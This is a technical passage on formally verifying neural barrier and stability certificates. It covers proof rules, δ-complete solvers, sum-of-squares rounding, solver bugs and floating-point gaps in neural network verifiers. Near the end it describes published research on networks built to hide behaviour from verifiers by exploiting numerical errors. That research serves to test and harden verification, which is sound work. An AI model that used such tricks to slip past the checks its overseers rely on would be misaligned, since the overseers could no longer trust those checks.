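Both groups handle kinks by finding which directions of motion keep the state inside the set B ≤ 0. At a boundary point, these directions form the tangent cone. On a smooth stretch of boundary the cone is a half-space, and at the top corner of the diamond it is the wedge between the two edges. By a theorem that generalises Mitio Nagumo's work, if f is locally Lipschitz, trajectories that start in a closed set never leave it if and only if f(x) lies in the tangent cone at every boundary point x. Locally Lipschitz means that, near any state, the difference between f at two points is at most some constant times the distance between them.

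The tangent cone can be defined in more than one way. A direction belongs to the Bouligand tangent cone at a point if, as a step from that point in that direction gets shorter, the distance from its end to the set shrinks faster than the step's length. It belongs to the Clarke tangent cone only if the same holds from all nearby points of the set, so the Clarke cone can be smaller. For example, if B(x, y) = min(x, y), the set B ≤ 0 is the plane without the quadrant where x and y are both positive. At the origin, the Bouligand cone contains every direction except those that point into the missing quadrant. The Clarke cone contains only the directions in which neither x nor y increases.

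Ren and colleagues rely on the fact that testing either cone over the whole boundary gives the same result. In the example, the motion must have x′ ≤ 0 on one edge of the missing quadrant and y′ ≤ 0 on the other. Since f is continuous, both inequalities also hold at the origin, where the edges meet, which is why the two tests agree.

This leads to a condition that a checker can test region by region. In region i, the network computes a linear formula, B(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. Ren and colleagues call a full-dimensional region valid if the set where this formula is zero cuts through its interior or contains one of its faces. They prove that trajectories never leave the set B ≤ 0 if and only if, for every valid region i,

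wᵢ·f(x) ≤ 0 for every x in region i with B(x) = 0.

(They use the opposite sign for B, so their inequality has ≥ 0.) Each region includes its edges, so at a corner the motion has to satisfy the inequality of every valid region that meets there. This is exactly the condition for the Clarke cone.

The inequality does not need to be strict here, although a non-strict inequality failed to rule out x³, because wᵢ cannot be zero in a valid region. If it were, B would be constant there, and the region could be valid only if B were 0 throughout. Ren and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that B is zero only on the boundary of the set and negative everywhere inside it. They also assume that the set has an interior and no stray lines or points attached. The vector wᵢ therefore points straight out of the set, and wᵢ·f(x) ≤ 0 means that the motion has no outward component. A strict inequality would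 reject some good certificates because it rules out a product of zero, which occurs when the state moves along the boundary. For the rotating point, B = x² + y² − 1 never changes along a trajectory, so no trajectory leaves the unit disc, yet the Lie derivative is zero and not negative.

The non-strict condition depends on f being Lipschitz. Let x′ = 2√|x| and B(x) = x. At x = 0 the gradient of B is 1 and f is zero, so the condition holds. But one solution starts at −1, follows x(t) = −(1 − t)² until it reaches zero at t = 1, then follows x(t) = (t − 1)² and reaches 1 at t = 2. Another solution starts at the same place and stays at zero once it gets there. Both are possible because √|x| is infinitely steep at zero and so not Lipschitz. This candidate fails the strict condition, whose proof works for any differentiable trajectory, even when solutions are not unique.

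Some rules therefore depend on the assumption that solutions are unique, and some on the assumption that they exist. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, recall the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which gives a unique solution for some period around the starting time if f is locally Lipschitz. That solution may not exist for all time. For example, if x′ = x² and x(0) = 1, the state goes to infinity at t = 1. Doll and Shames, like Cao and colleagues, assume that solutions exist for all time, while Ren and colleagues claim safety only for as long as the solution exists. If the set where B ≤ 0 is bounded, a trajectory that stays in it can't go to infinity, so the two approaches give the same guarantee.

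### What the exact conditions cost

Zhang and colleagues' condition is also necessary and sufficient, but it has a separate rule for places where regions meet. There, the motion has to enter at least one of the regions and satisfy that region's inequality. When n regions share a point, Ren and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to examine under this condition, compared with at most n regions under their own method. They also point out that standard optimisers do not accept the strict inequalities in Zhang and colleagues' condition. Replacing them with non-strict ones keeps the method safe, but a certificate that fails the altered test may still be valid.

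Part of this advantage comes from solving a narrower problem. Ren and colleagues consider a system x′ = f(x) in which any controller is already part of f, whereas Zhang and colleagues ask whether each state has a permitted input that satisfies the conditions. In the second problem, the best input may change abruptly from one edge to the next, so meeting the conditions on the edges does not guarantee that the corner's condition holds, as the diamond shows.

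The same network can also pass one check and fail the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a network for a drone that has to avoid a tree trunk. It failed when dReal checked it together with a particular steering law, because that law made B rise at a rate of 1.30 at one state near the boundary. Without any steering, B would have fallen there at a rate of 0.0095, so an acceptable input existed. Their method accepted the network. The resulting certificate covers any controller that obeys the conditions on B, which this steering law on its own does not.

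Ren and colleagues tested their method on 24 learned networks for four systems, using another group's published training code. Their results add up as follows:

| System | Dimensions | Networks | Verified | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 24 | 17 | 7 |

All seven falsified networks broke the third condition, and the other 17 met all three conditions. The falsified networks were mostly among the larger ones for their system, but 24 networks are too few to conclude much from that.

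All four systems are safe, and certificates for them are not hard to find. In Decay, every coordinate follows xᵢ′ = −xᵢ(1 + ‖x‖²), so the state moves straight towards the origin. It starts within 0.2 of the origin, and the nearest unsafe state is more than 6 away. The function B = ‖x‖² − 1 is an obvious certificate, with a Lie derivative of −4 on its boundary. Yet two of the four networks trained for this system were invalid certificates.

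When Ren and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' program on the same networks, it verified only five, all for Arch3. On the others it either gave no verdict or ran out of memory. The five results also assume that the optimiser found the true optimum each time. Ren and colleagues' program was faster in all but one of the cases that both completed. It was still slow in higher dimensions, taking between 4 seconds and more than eight and a half hours per network. The slowest was a network for Decay with just two layers of 12 neurons. Nearly all of that time went into listing its 7,728 valid regions rather than checking them.

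Zhang and colleagues used larger networks in their own tests. Their program handled a two-dimensional problem with a 1,024-neuron network in under two minutes. dReal and Z3 had not finished after three hours on most of the two-dimensional networks. Zhang and colleagues' program took just under four hours on a six-dimensional spacecraft problem with layers of 32 neurons.

Ren and colleagues' program lists the regions by finding one valid region and then moving from neighbour to neighbour along the boundary. The theorem that it finds them all also assumes that the boundary is in one piece, which the program does not check. If the set B ≤ 0 included a separate island between the initial and unsafe sets, the search might start on the island's boundary and never reach the boundary around the initial set. The island could then pass every test while trajectories escaped elsewhere, because even an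 exact condition covers only the boundary that the program visits. Nothing suggests that this happened in their experiments.

### Proofs of the rules themselves

A proof rule is a theorem, so a proof assistant can check it. Each rule needs checking only once, however many certificates rely on it. The non-strict rule that accepts x³ would fail this check because it is false and so has no valid proof.

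Some tools build the barrier certificate rule into their own logic instead. *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (2015) adds such a rule to KeYmaera, a prover for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. The rule produces three proof obligations. In the worked example, two were trivial, and KeYmaera passed the third to dReal. A rule added this way becomes part of the trusted base unless someone derives it from the prover's existing rules. Doll and Shames note that KeYmaera's successor, KeYmaera X, also relies on SMT solvers and the algebra program Mathematica. Users then have to trust those outside tools as well as the prover.

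Doll and Shames are building a library of control theory in Lean, where a small kernel checks every proof. One of the two main theorems they present gives conditions for stability, meaning that trajectories starting close enough to a set K remain close to it. The theorem requires a continuous function V that is zero exactly on K, positive elsewhere and never increasing along a trajectory. For some positive δ₀, the states with V ≤ δ₀ must also form a compact set, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded. Without this requirement, V could approach zero far from K, so a small value of V would not guarantee that the state is near K.

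Writing the proof for a machine also shows which assumptions it does not need. Doll and Shames' argument never uses the continuity of the motion, so the theorem covers systems that jump. However, its condition on V applies to whole trajectories, while a solver tests the Lie derivative at individual states. Applying the theorem to a learned certificate therefore also requires showing that the sign of the derivative implies the required behaviour of V over time, which depends on differentiability and the existence of solutions.

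Cao and colleagues report proving in Lean that each of their sets of certificate conditions implies the property it is meant to certify, including the barrier rules for continuous and discrete time. Their discrete-time rule is weaker than the one Taheri and colleagues use. It lets B rise from one step to the next, as long as every state in X with B ≤ 0 is followed by a state with B ≤ 0. This relaxation admits more certificates but needs a new argument, so a formal proof is especially useful. The proof still takes the premises about the domain and the existence of solutions as hypotheses, which a user has to establish for the system at hand.

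## When does a solver's "no counterexample" amount to a proof?

Once the proof rule is valid, the safety claim depends on a solver's finding that no state violates an obligation. Solvers reach that finding by exact algebra, by bounding functions over small boxes, or by numerical optimisation. Edwards and colleagues describe SMT solvers as sound without qualification. That is fair for the algorithms, but it is an assumption about the programs that implement them. Numerical optimisation doesn't guarantee soundness even in theory.

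### Exact answers for polynomials

For the system x′ = −x with the candidate B(x) = x² − 1, the third obligation fails if some x satisfies both x² − 1 = 0 and −2x² ≥ 0. The first polynomial is zero at −1 and 1, and the second is zero at 0. These three points divide the line into four open intervals. Neither polynomial can change sign within an interval, because it would have to pass through zero. A solver therefore only needs to test the three points and one number from each interval. None of these seven numbers meets both conditions, so the query has no solution.

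Cylindrical algebraic decomposition extends this idea to several variables by dividing space into cells on which no polynomial in the query changes sign. It needs no rounding, since a program can store √2 exactly as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2". However, the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of variables. Peruffo and colleagues note that *Barrier Certificates Revisited* used this method to recheck certificates from a numerical optimiser, and that the method scales badly.

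According to Cao and colleagues, the SMT solvers Z3, cvc5 and Yices give exact verdicts on kinds of arithmetic that have a decision procedure, including polynomial formulas. They took the 81 certificates that their full loop had verified and rechecked them with SMT solvers alone. The solvers confirmed all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, in 1.65 seconds on average, but only 18 of the 40 for other systems. The polynomial result is partly explained by the original run, which had also used only SMT solvers on those systems. Raising the time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per obligation added only one certificate.

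### What δ-sat leaves open

Once a formula contains sines, no algorithm can decide every query. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that the problem becomes decidable again if the solver may blur one of its two answers. Their method first rewrites every condition as an equation f = 0. An inequality g ≥ 0, for example, becomes g − v = 0 with a new variable v that can't be negative. The δ-weakening of the query replaces each f = 0 by |f| ≤ δ. A δ-complete procedure always stops with one of two correct answers:

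- unsat: the original query has no solution.
- δ-sat: the weakened query has a solution.

Every variable must have a finite range. The solver dReal follows this scheme.

Suppose a solver is asked to find an x between −1 and 1 with x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0, and δ is 0.001. No such x exists, because the left side is always at least 0.0005. The weakened query, x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0.001, holds for every x within about 0.022 of 0. Unsat and δ-sat are therefore both correct, and Gao and colleagues allow the solver to return either. With δ = 0.0001, the weakened query has no solution, so only unsat is correct.

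A simplified version of their proof shows why the solver can always find a correct answer. If 10,001 grid points are spaced 0.0002 apart from −1 to 1, every x in that range lies within 0.0001 of one of them. Over that distance, x² + 0.0005 changes by at most 0.0002. If the query had a solution, the nearest grid point would therefore have a value of at most 0.0002. So if every grid point has a value above 0.0002, the solver can return unsat. If some grid point has a value of at most 0.001, it can return δ-sat. At least one of these conditions always holds, and the gap between the two thresholds leaves room for rounding errors. Here the smallest value on the grid is 0.0005, at x = 0, so both conditions hold and the solver can return either answer.

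A grid this fine would need about 10²⁴ points in six dimensions. Practical solvers work with boxes instead of points, a technique called interval constraint propagation. For each box, the solver computes a range that contains every value the function takes there. It discards or shrinks boxes whose range rules out a solution, and splits the rest. On the interval from −1 to 1, x² lies between 0 and 1, so x² + 0.0005 lies between 0.0005 and 1.0005. This range excludes zero and all negative numbers, so the solver can return unsat immediately.

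Shifting the coordinate by one turns the same query into x² − 2x + 1.0005 ≤ 0 on the interval from 0 to 2. A solver that bounds the terms separately gets 0 to 4 for x² and −4 to 0 for −2x, so its range for the sum is −2.9995 to 5.0005. Because this range includes negative values, the solver can't rule out a solution. If it then tries the midpoint x = 1, it gets 0.0005, which satisfies the weakened query, and it may stop with δ-sat. The solver may therefore give different answers to two mathematically equivalent queries because they are written differently.

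An unsat from dReal is a proof because it applies to the original query. The solver discards a box only if the computed range rules out a real solution there, and it can guard against rounding errors by rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. Weakening the query can only add solutions, so it never hides a counterexample.

A δ-sat answer neither refutes the certificate nor proves it. The solver returns δ-sat both for x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0, which has no real solution, and for x² − 0.0005 ≤ 0, which has the solution x = 0.

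The effect of δ depends on the scale of the formula. Multiplying the first query by 1,000 gives 1000x² + 0.5 ≤ 0. At δ = 0.001, the weakened version no longer has a solution, so the solver has to return unsat. Multiplying a barrier certificate by a positive constant can likewise turn δ-sat into unsat without changing what the certificate proves.

Some obligations are true but fail when relaxed by any positive δ. One example arises in proving that x′ = −x is stable, with V(x) = x² as the energy-like function. The proof requires V to be positive everywhere except at the origin, so the solver searches for an x ≠ 0 with x² ≤ 0. None exists, but for every positive δ some non-zero x satisfies x² ≤ δ. A δ-complete solver may therefore return δ-sat at every precision setting, and rescaling V doesn't help. Barrier certificates usually avoid this problem because the strict inequality on a bounded boundary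 leaves a positive margin, however small.

Gao and colleagues argue that a δ-sat answer reveals a real weakness, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly be regarded as safe in practice. This is persuasive when the query describes the system's motion, but when it describes a certificate, δ-sat may only mean that this certificate has little slack. The system may be robust, and another certificate, or the same one multiplied by 1,000, may pass easily.

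### Treating an open question as a success

A δ-complete solver can't return unsat for a false obligation, so it returns δ-sat for every one of them. A tool that counted δ-sat as success would therefore accept every false candidate on which the solver finished.

A more careful tool might look at the state that comes with the δ-sat answer, and accept the candidate if that state doesn't violate the original condition. This is unsound too. Suppose a candidate fails wherever

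p(x) = x²(x − 1)² + 0.0005(1 − 2x) ≤ 0.

At x = 0, p is 0.0005. With δ = 0.001 the solver may report this point, and substitution shows that it is a false alarm. But the candidate does fail at x = 1, where p is −0.0005, and the solver stopped before checking that point.

We learn even less from a timeout, because the solver hasn't finished searching. The solver can time out on difficult candidates whether they are true or false, so a tool that accepted timeouts would let false ones through.

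Treating these answers as refutations would mean rejecting valid certificates, though. The 81 certificates that Cao and colleagues verified produced 296 obligations. Solvers returned unsat on 253 of them and δ-sat on 8, and timed out on 13. Lean later proved all 21 obligations that had returned δ-sat or timed out. The sample contains only certificates that passed in the end, so it doesn't tell us how often δ-sat means that a candidate is good, but it does show that solvers regularly return δ-sat on true obligations.

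In Peruffo and colleagues' loop, spurious counterexamples are harmless because they only become extra training points for the network. If the query about the boundary B = 0 times out, the solver looks for violations in the wider belt |B| < 0.05 instead. This makes the test harder to pass, because every violation on the boundary is also a violation in the belt. An approximation is safe when it can only add counterexamples, but shrinking the region that the solver searches can exclude real ones.

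### Rounding errors in sums of squares

Sum-of-squares tools write a polynomial as p(x) = zᵀQz, where z is a list of simple terms such as 1, x and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, then zᵀQz is a sum of squares and p is never negative. An optimiser searches for Q in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. The Q it returns therefore reproduces the coefficients of p only approximately, and an eigenvalue it treats as zero may be slightly negative.

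An optimiser's numerical tolerance can lead it to certify a polynomial as nonnegative when it isn't. For example, p(x) = (x² − 1)² − 10⁻⁹ is negative at x = 1, but an optimiser that tolerates errors of 10⁻⁸ may return (x² − 1)² as its decomposition, since every coefficient agrees with p to within 10⁻⁹. Peruffo and colleagues therefore call sum-of-squares synthesis unsound, and Edwards and colleagues call it "generally unsound". As we saw earlier, Z3 found a real counterexample to one certificate from SOSTOOLS.

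The result can still be the starting point for a proof. Suppose the matrix Q has s rows, and the difference between p and zᵀQz has no coefficient larger than ε. This difference equals zᵀEz for some symmetric matrix E with no entry larger than ε, so p = zᵀ(Q + E)z exactly. Adding E lowers the smallest eigenvalue of Q by at most sε. If that eigenvalue is at least sε, then Q + E is positive semidefinite and p is a sum of squares.

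For example, let p(x) = 2x² − 2x + 1 and z = (1, x), and suppose the optimiser returns the matrix with rows (1.000001, −1) and (−1, 1.999999). Two coefficients are off by 10⁻⁶, so s = 2 and sε = 0.000002. Subtracting 0.000002 from each diagonal entry makes the top left entry 0.999999 and the determinant about 1. Both are positive, so both eigenvalues of this two-by-two matrix are positive, and the proof is complete. A program can check larger matrices with exact fractions, or with floating-point arithmetic if it also bounds the rounding error.

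The false claim about (x² − 1)² − 10⁻⁹ fails this test. With z = (1, x²), the matrix for (x² − 1)² has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which leaves no room for error. The test therefore also can't confirm a slightly inaccurate decomposition of (x² − 1)², although that polynomial is never negative. Such cases need a decomposition with exact coefficients. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) cites work on both approaches, by Peyrl and Parrilo on decompositions with rational coefficients and by Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan on validating the output of numerical solvers for polynomial invariants.

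Validation can be hard. Gao and colleagues give the example of Flyspeck, a project to formally prove Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. The project's hardest computational part was validating the numerical procedures in the original proof, and this was still unfinished when they wrote in 2012. Another option is to pass the polynomial to an exact solver, but Peruffo and colleagues found that optimisers tend to return coefficients of very different sizes with many decimal digits. Solvers handle these poorly even after rounding.

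### Optimisers that stop too early

A checker can also treat an obligation as an optimisation problem. To confirm that B is positive on the unsafe set, it minimises B there and checks that the minimum is positive. If the problem is convex, any local minimum is also the global one, so the only remaining concern is numerical error. Obligations about nonlinear systems are often not convex, so a local minimum may not be the global one.

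Suppose the unsafe set is the interval from −2 to 2 and the candidate is B(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x + 0.2. An optimiser that starts at x = 1 and moves downhill stops near x = 0.96, where B is about 0.49. Every nearby value is higher, so it returns 0.49 as the minimum, and the obligation seems to hold. But B is −0.1 at x = −1, so the obligation fails.

If the optimiser had started on the other side and found the negative value, that one state would have refuted the candidate. So a local optimum can't prove the obligation, although it can serve as a counterexample. A proof requires a lower bound on B over the whole unsafe set. Global optimisers obtain one by splitting the set into pieces and bounding B on each piece, much as dReal does with boxes. The bound must also account for rounding, and the user has to check that the program stopped because the bound was good enough and not because it ran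 out of time.

### Earlier tools under exact conditions

Cao and colleagues measured how much these differences matter in practice. They ran five earlier tools on the benchmark systems each supports, 51 in all, and counted the certificates each tool accepted under its own conditions. They then rechecked those certificates with the same type of checker under the exact conditions.

| Tool | Checker | Systems tried | Accepted under its own conditions | Accepted under exact conditions |
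|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial synthesis | Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| Fossil 2.0 | SMT solver | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural barrier functions | Linear bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | SMT solver | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF | Numerical sum of squares | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| At least one tool | | 51 | 19 | 11 |

The rows add up to one more than the totals because two tools verified the same system. Of the methods that had successes, only linear bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, lost none of them.

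Four certificates were lost because the recheck ended in δ-sat. By subtraction, three of these came from Fossil and the fourth was the only one from the reinforcement-learning tool, which generates formulas for stability certificates. The other four came from SynNLF, which trains polynomial networks to prove stability.

The tools' conditions differ from the exact ones. Fossil's released version runs dReal with δ = 10⁻⁵, and the stability example in its documentation leaves out a ball of radius 0.01 around the equilibrium. The reinforcement-learning tool leaves out a ball of radius e⁻³, or about 0.05. Outside the ball, it requires V to be above e⁻¹² (about 0.000006) and V's rate of change to be below −e⁻¹². SynNLF runs a floating-point sum-of-squares check in the optimiser MOSEK, with an offset of 0.0005 in the condition on the derivative.

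Leaving out a ball around the origin can change the property that the certificate proves. Consider x′ = 0.001x − 10x³ and V(x) = x². The rate of change of V is 0.002x² − 20x⁴. Wherever |x| is at least 0.05, V is at least 0.0025 and its rate of change is at most −0.00012, so V comfortably meets the reinforcement-learning tool's conditions. But the origin is unstable, and a state close to it drifts away and settles at 0.01 or −0.01. The certificate proves only that trajectories get close to the origin, which is weaker than stability but may be all an engineer needs.

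The eight lost certificates may still be valid. Cao and colleagues treat both δ-sat and indecisive sum-of-squares results as inconclusive, and their comparison lists no violating state for any of the eight. Some of the losses may come from the recheck itself. Stability conditions that include the origin have no margin there, so dReal may well return δ-sat for a valid certificate, just as it may for V(x) = x² and x′ = −x. Cao and colleagues also list a δ of 10⁻³ for dReal, a hundred times coarser than Fossil's, which could account for some of Fossil's losses if they used it in the recheck. The figures are best read as the number of certificates proven to meet the exact conditions, which fell from an apparent 19 to 11.

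### Bugs in the solvers

An exact algorithm's "no counterexample" is a proof only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. Researchers look for implementation errors by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) generates test formulas by swapping operators in existing ones for others that take the same types of input. It documents soundness bugs in both Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. In one case CVC4, with its default settings, returned unsat for a formula that has a solution, and a solver with that kind of bug could certify a dangerous system.

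Many of the documented bugs involve text strings, sets or fixed-length binary numbers, which rarely appear in barrier certificates. Others are more relevant. CVC4 simplified square roots in a way that isn't always valid, and obligations that involve distances can contain square roots. Z3 had a long-standing bug in its procedure for eliminating quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists").

Newer campaigns still find errors. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had a language model read the solvers' documentation and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. Their tool removes parts of existing formulas, fills the gaps with these pieces, and checks whether several solvers behave differently on the result. They reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40.

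These totals cover every kind of bug, so they don't show how many were wrong unsat answers. In the example that Sun and colleagues explain in detail, cvc5 rejected a valid solution. The formula contained the phrase "there exists an integer f", although f appeared nowhere else. Removing the phrase made the bug disappear, even though it had almost no bearing on the part that went wrong. A solver may therefore handle one version of an obligation correctly and fail on an equivalent one.

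A wrong unsat ("no counterexample") is a greater safety risk than a wrong sat because it is harder to detect. Anyone can expose a wrong sat by substituting the reported state into the formula, but an unsat answer comes with nothing to check unless the solver also writes a proof log.

The number of reported bugs is a poor measure of the risk for any one certificate. Fuzzers are designed to produce strange formulas and test recently added features, while the arithmetic in a typical barrier obligation is handled by some of the older and more heavily used parts of a solver. Developers have also fixed most of the reported bugs, so the risk depends on the solver version. Cao and colleagues list the versions they used, including Z3 4.15.4 and cvc5 1.3.3.

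Both campaigns tested Z3 and a solver from the CVC family, so their results are not evidence about dReal, whose soundness also depends on correct interval arithmetic. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal can produce logical proofs of its answers, which would reduce the need to trust it.

### Does it help if two solvers agree?

Cao and colleagues' system runs several solvers on the same obligation at once and accepts the obligation if any of them returns unsat. This settles more obligations, but a wrong unsat from any solver can let a false certificate through. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four solvers wrongly returned unsat on one false obligation in 1,000. The system would then accept up to 4 in 1,000. If it required two solvers to agree and their errors were independent, a given pair would wrongly agree on only one in a million.

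Real solvers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the solvers' developers read the same papers and may misunderstand the same part of a theory. Fuzzing that compares solvers' answers has the same weakness, since it can't detect an error that all the solvers make. Agreement between solvers is still useful evidence, because many known bugs are mistakes in one solver's simplification rules, which another solver would have no particular reason to repeat.

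Two solvers' results contradict each other only when one is unsat and the other is sat. Substituting the reported state into the formula then shows which result is wrong. If Z3 returns unsat for x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0 and dReal returns δ-sat, both are right. If one solver returns unsat and another times out, the timeout neither confirms nor contradicts the unsat result.

Checking a result with a second solver is easiest for polynomial obligations, where it is least needed. Several exact solvers can handle these, and they often finish within seconds, so requiring two matching answers may add little time. Fewer solvers can handle functions such as sine and cosine, and sometimes only one can accept the query, as in the earlier example with a cosine and an unbounded domain.

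Agreement also can't reveal an unfaithful encoding, because all the solvers receive the same formula.

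## How reliable are the tools that check neural networks?

SMT solvers slow down sharply when an obligation contains a large neural network, which may be the controller, the certificate B, or both. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to rule out. Engineers therefore use neural network verifiers, programs that exploit a network's layered structure.

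These verifiers only check whether a network's output satisfies a given inequality for every input in a given set. The first two obligations on a neural B have this form. The third also involves the vector field and, in continuous time, the gradient of B, so the verifier has to bound those as well.

Researchers have mostly tested the reliability of these tools on image classifiers. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. It is robust at an image if no change of size up to ε alters its choice, meaning the chosen class's score minus any other score stays positive for every input within ε of the image. The requirement that B be positive on the unsafe set has the same form, so the same errors can affect both checks.

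### How the verifiers work

Suppose the unsafe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and the candidate is a network with two neurons:

B(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This equals 1.5 − |x|, so its lowest value on the interval is 0.5 and the obligation holds. A verifier has to prove this from the network's weights.

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Both neurons receive inputs between −1 and 1, so both outputs lie between 0 and 1, and B lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Bound propagation therefore cannot rule out a negative B. The range is too wide because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although one does so only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1.

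More refined versions, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, bound each neuron's output with formulas in x instead of plain ranges. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the two neurons give at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and the total is 1. B is therefore at least 0.5, which proves the obligation.

Branch and bound splits the input set when the bounds are too loose, as dReal does with its boxes. On the half from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so even plain ranges show that B is at least 0.5. The same holds on the other half with the neurons swapped.

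Mixed-integer encoding hands the whole problem to an optimiser. For a neuron with input z and output h, where z is between −1 and 1, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a.

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0, so they describe a ReLU exactly. The optimiser then minimises 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ and returns 0.5. The verifier MIPVerify works this way, using the commercial optimiser Gurobi.

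Bound propagation alone is incomplete, because the ranges it computes may be too wide to prove a true claim. Branch-and-bound and mixed-integer encoding can be complete, at least in exact arithmetic, but may take exponential time.

### Which network did the verifier check?

The argument so far assumes exact arithmetic, but networks usually run in floating point. In double precision, neighbouring numbers around 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so rounding drops the 1 in (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ and the result is 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. A neuron that adds these three terms can output either value, depending on the order in which the software adds them.

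Software libraries choose the order of arithmetic operations for speed, and their choice can depend on the processor, the number of parallel threads and how many inputs the program handles at once. ONNX, the standard format for giving networks to verifiers, does not record this order, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. The result also depends on how many digits the computer keeps. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

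Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its claims are true of the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its claims are true of every output the running program can produce.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding its ranges outward, as dReal can. This makes it theoretically sound but not practically sound, because its ranges contain the exact answer but may not contain the output of the program it checks. For example, if the verifier computes 1 + 1 + 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ from left to right, every step is exact in double precision, so its range contains only the true answer, 2. But a program that computes 10¹⁶ + 1 + 1 − 10¹⁶ rounds away each 1 and outputs 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier had used the program's order, outward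 rounding would have given a range from 0 to 4, which contains both results.

Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the program may add numbers in any order, the computed range misses a possible output for some inputs and some order of addition in the verifier. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always prevent this. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding the order that gives the most extreme output is NP-hard.

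Theoretical soundness is enough if the certificate B serves only as a proof, but a neural controller needs practical soundness because it runs in the machine. In either case, a verifier that mishandles its own rounding can produce a false result.

### Finding images at the edge

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave the first systematic demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained robust classifiers on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). From each collection, they took 32 images at which MIPVerify had verified the network as robust. They then dimmed each image until the network only just passed verification, and looked for a permitted change to the image that altered the network's classification when it ran.

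The search was repeated on five implementations of the same network, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. It found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least one for every implementation on each collection. Of the 82, 32 came from an implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors.

MIPVerify and the running programs rounded differently, and the top two scores were so close that this could change the result. The figure of 82 in 320 doesn't measure how often MIPVerify is wrong about ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what it would accept. But it does show that a complete verifier's claim can be false of the program that runs.

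CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection, as it confirmed robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically to mislead CROWN, with a neuron exactly at the point of switching on. CROWN merged several layers into one before calculating, and the neuron stayed off in the merged version. The five implementations that ran the network computed the layers separately, so rounding errors could switch the neuron on and change the result. All five produced counterexamples.

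### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Whoever supplies the weights, such as an untrusted generator, can also hide behaviour from the verifier. Zombori and colleagues showed this in 2021 with networks that exploit numerical errors in the verifier's optimiser. Szász and colleagues tried this attack on ten configurations of eight verifiers. Three configurations missed the hidden behaviour, five detected it, and two could not be tested. The three that missed it all use some form of numerical optimisation.

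Szász and colleagues instead designed their own networks to target the running program. They started with an MNIST classifier and added a small component whose output depends on how the machine adds numbers. The network's accuracy is 98.11% in one environment but 0.11% in another. The environments were different combinations of two software libraries, two types of processor, and batches of one or ten images.

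| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Environments where it appeared | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A different precision from the verifier's | One of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

A trivial change in how a network was run could change its behavior. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the easiest network misclassified almost everything when it received one image at a time but worked normally when it received ten at once.

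None of the eight environments triggered the hidden behaviour of the network in the table's last row. In exact arithmetic that network behaves normally, so a verifier that approved it was right about the mathematical function. Szász and colleagues argue that the verifiers should have found the problem anyway, because listing every order of operations that a complex system might use is very hard. That is a reasonable demand for safety, but the developers of most of these tools never promised to meet it. The result counts more heavily against DeepPoly and a related tool, DeepZ, whose developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic.

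### Mistakes in the verifiers' code

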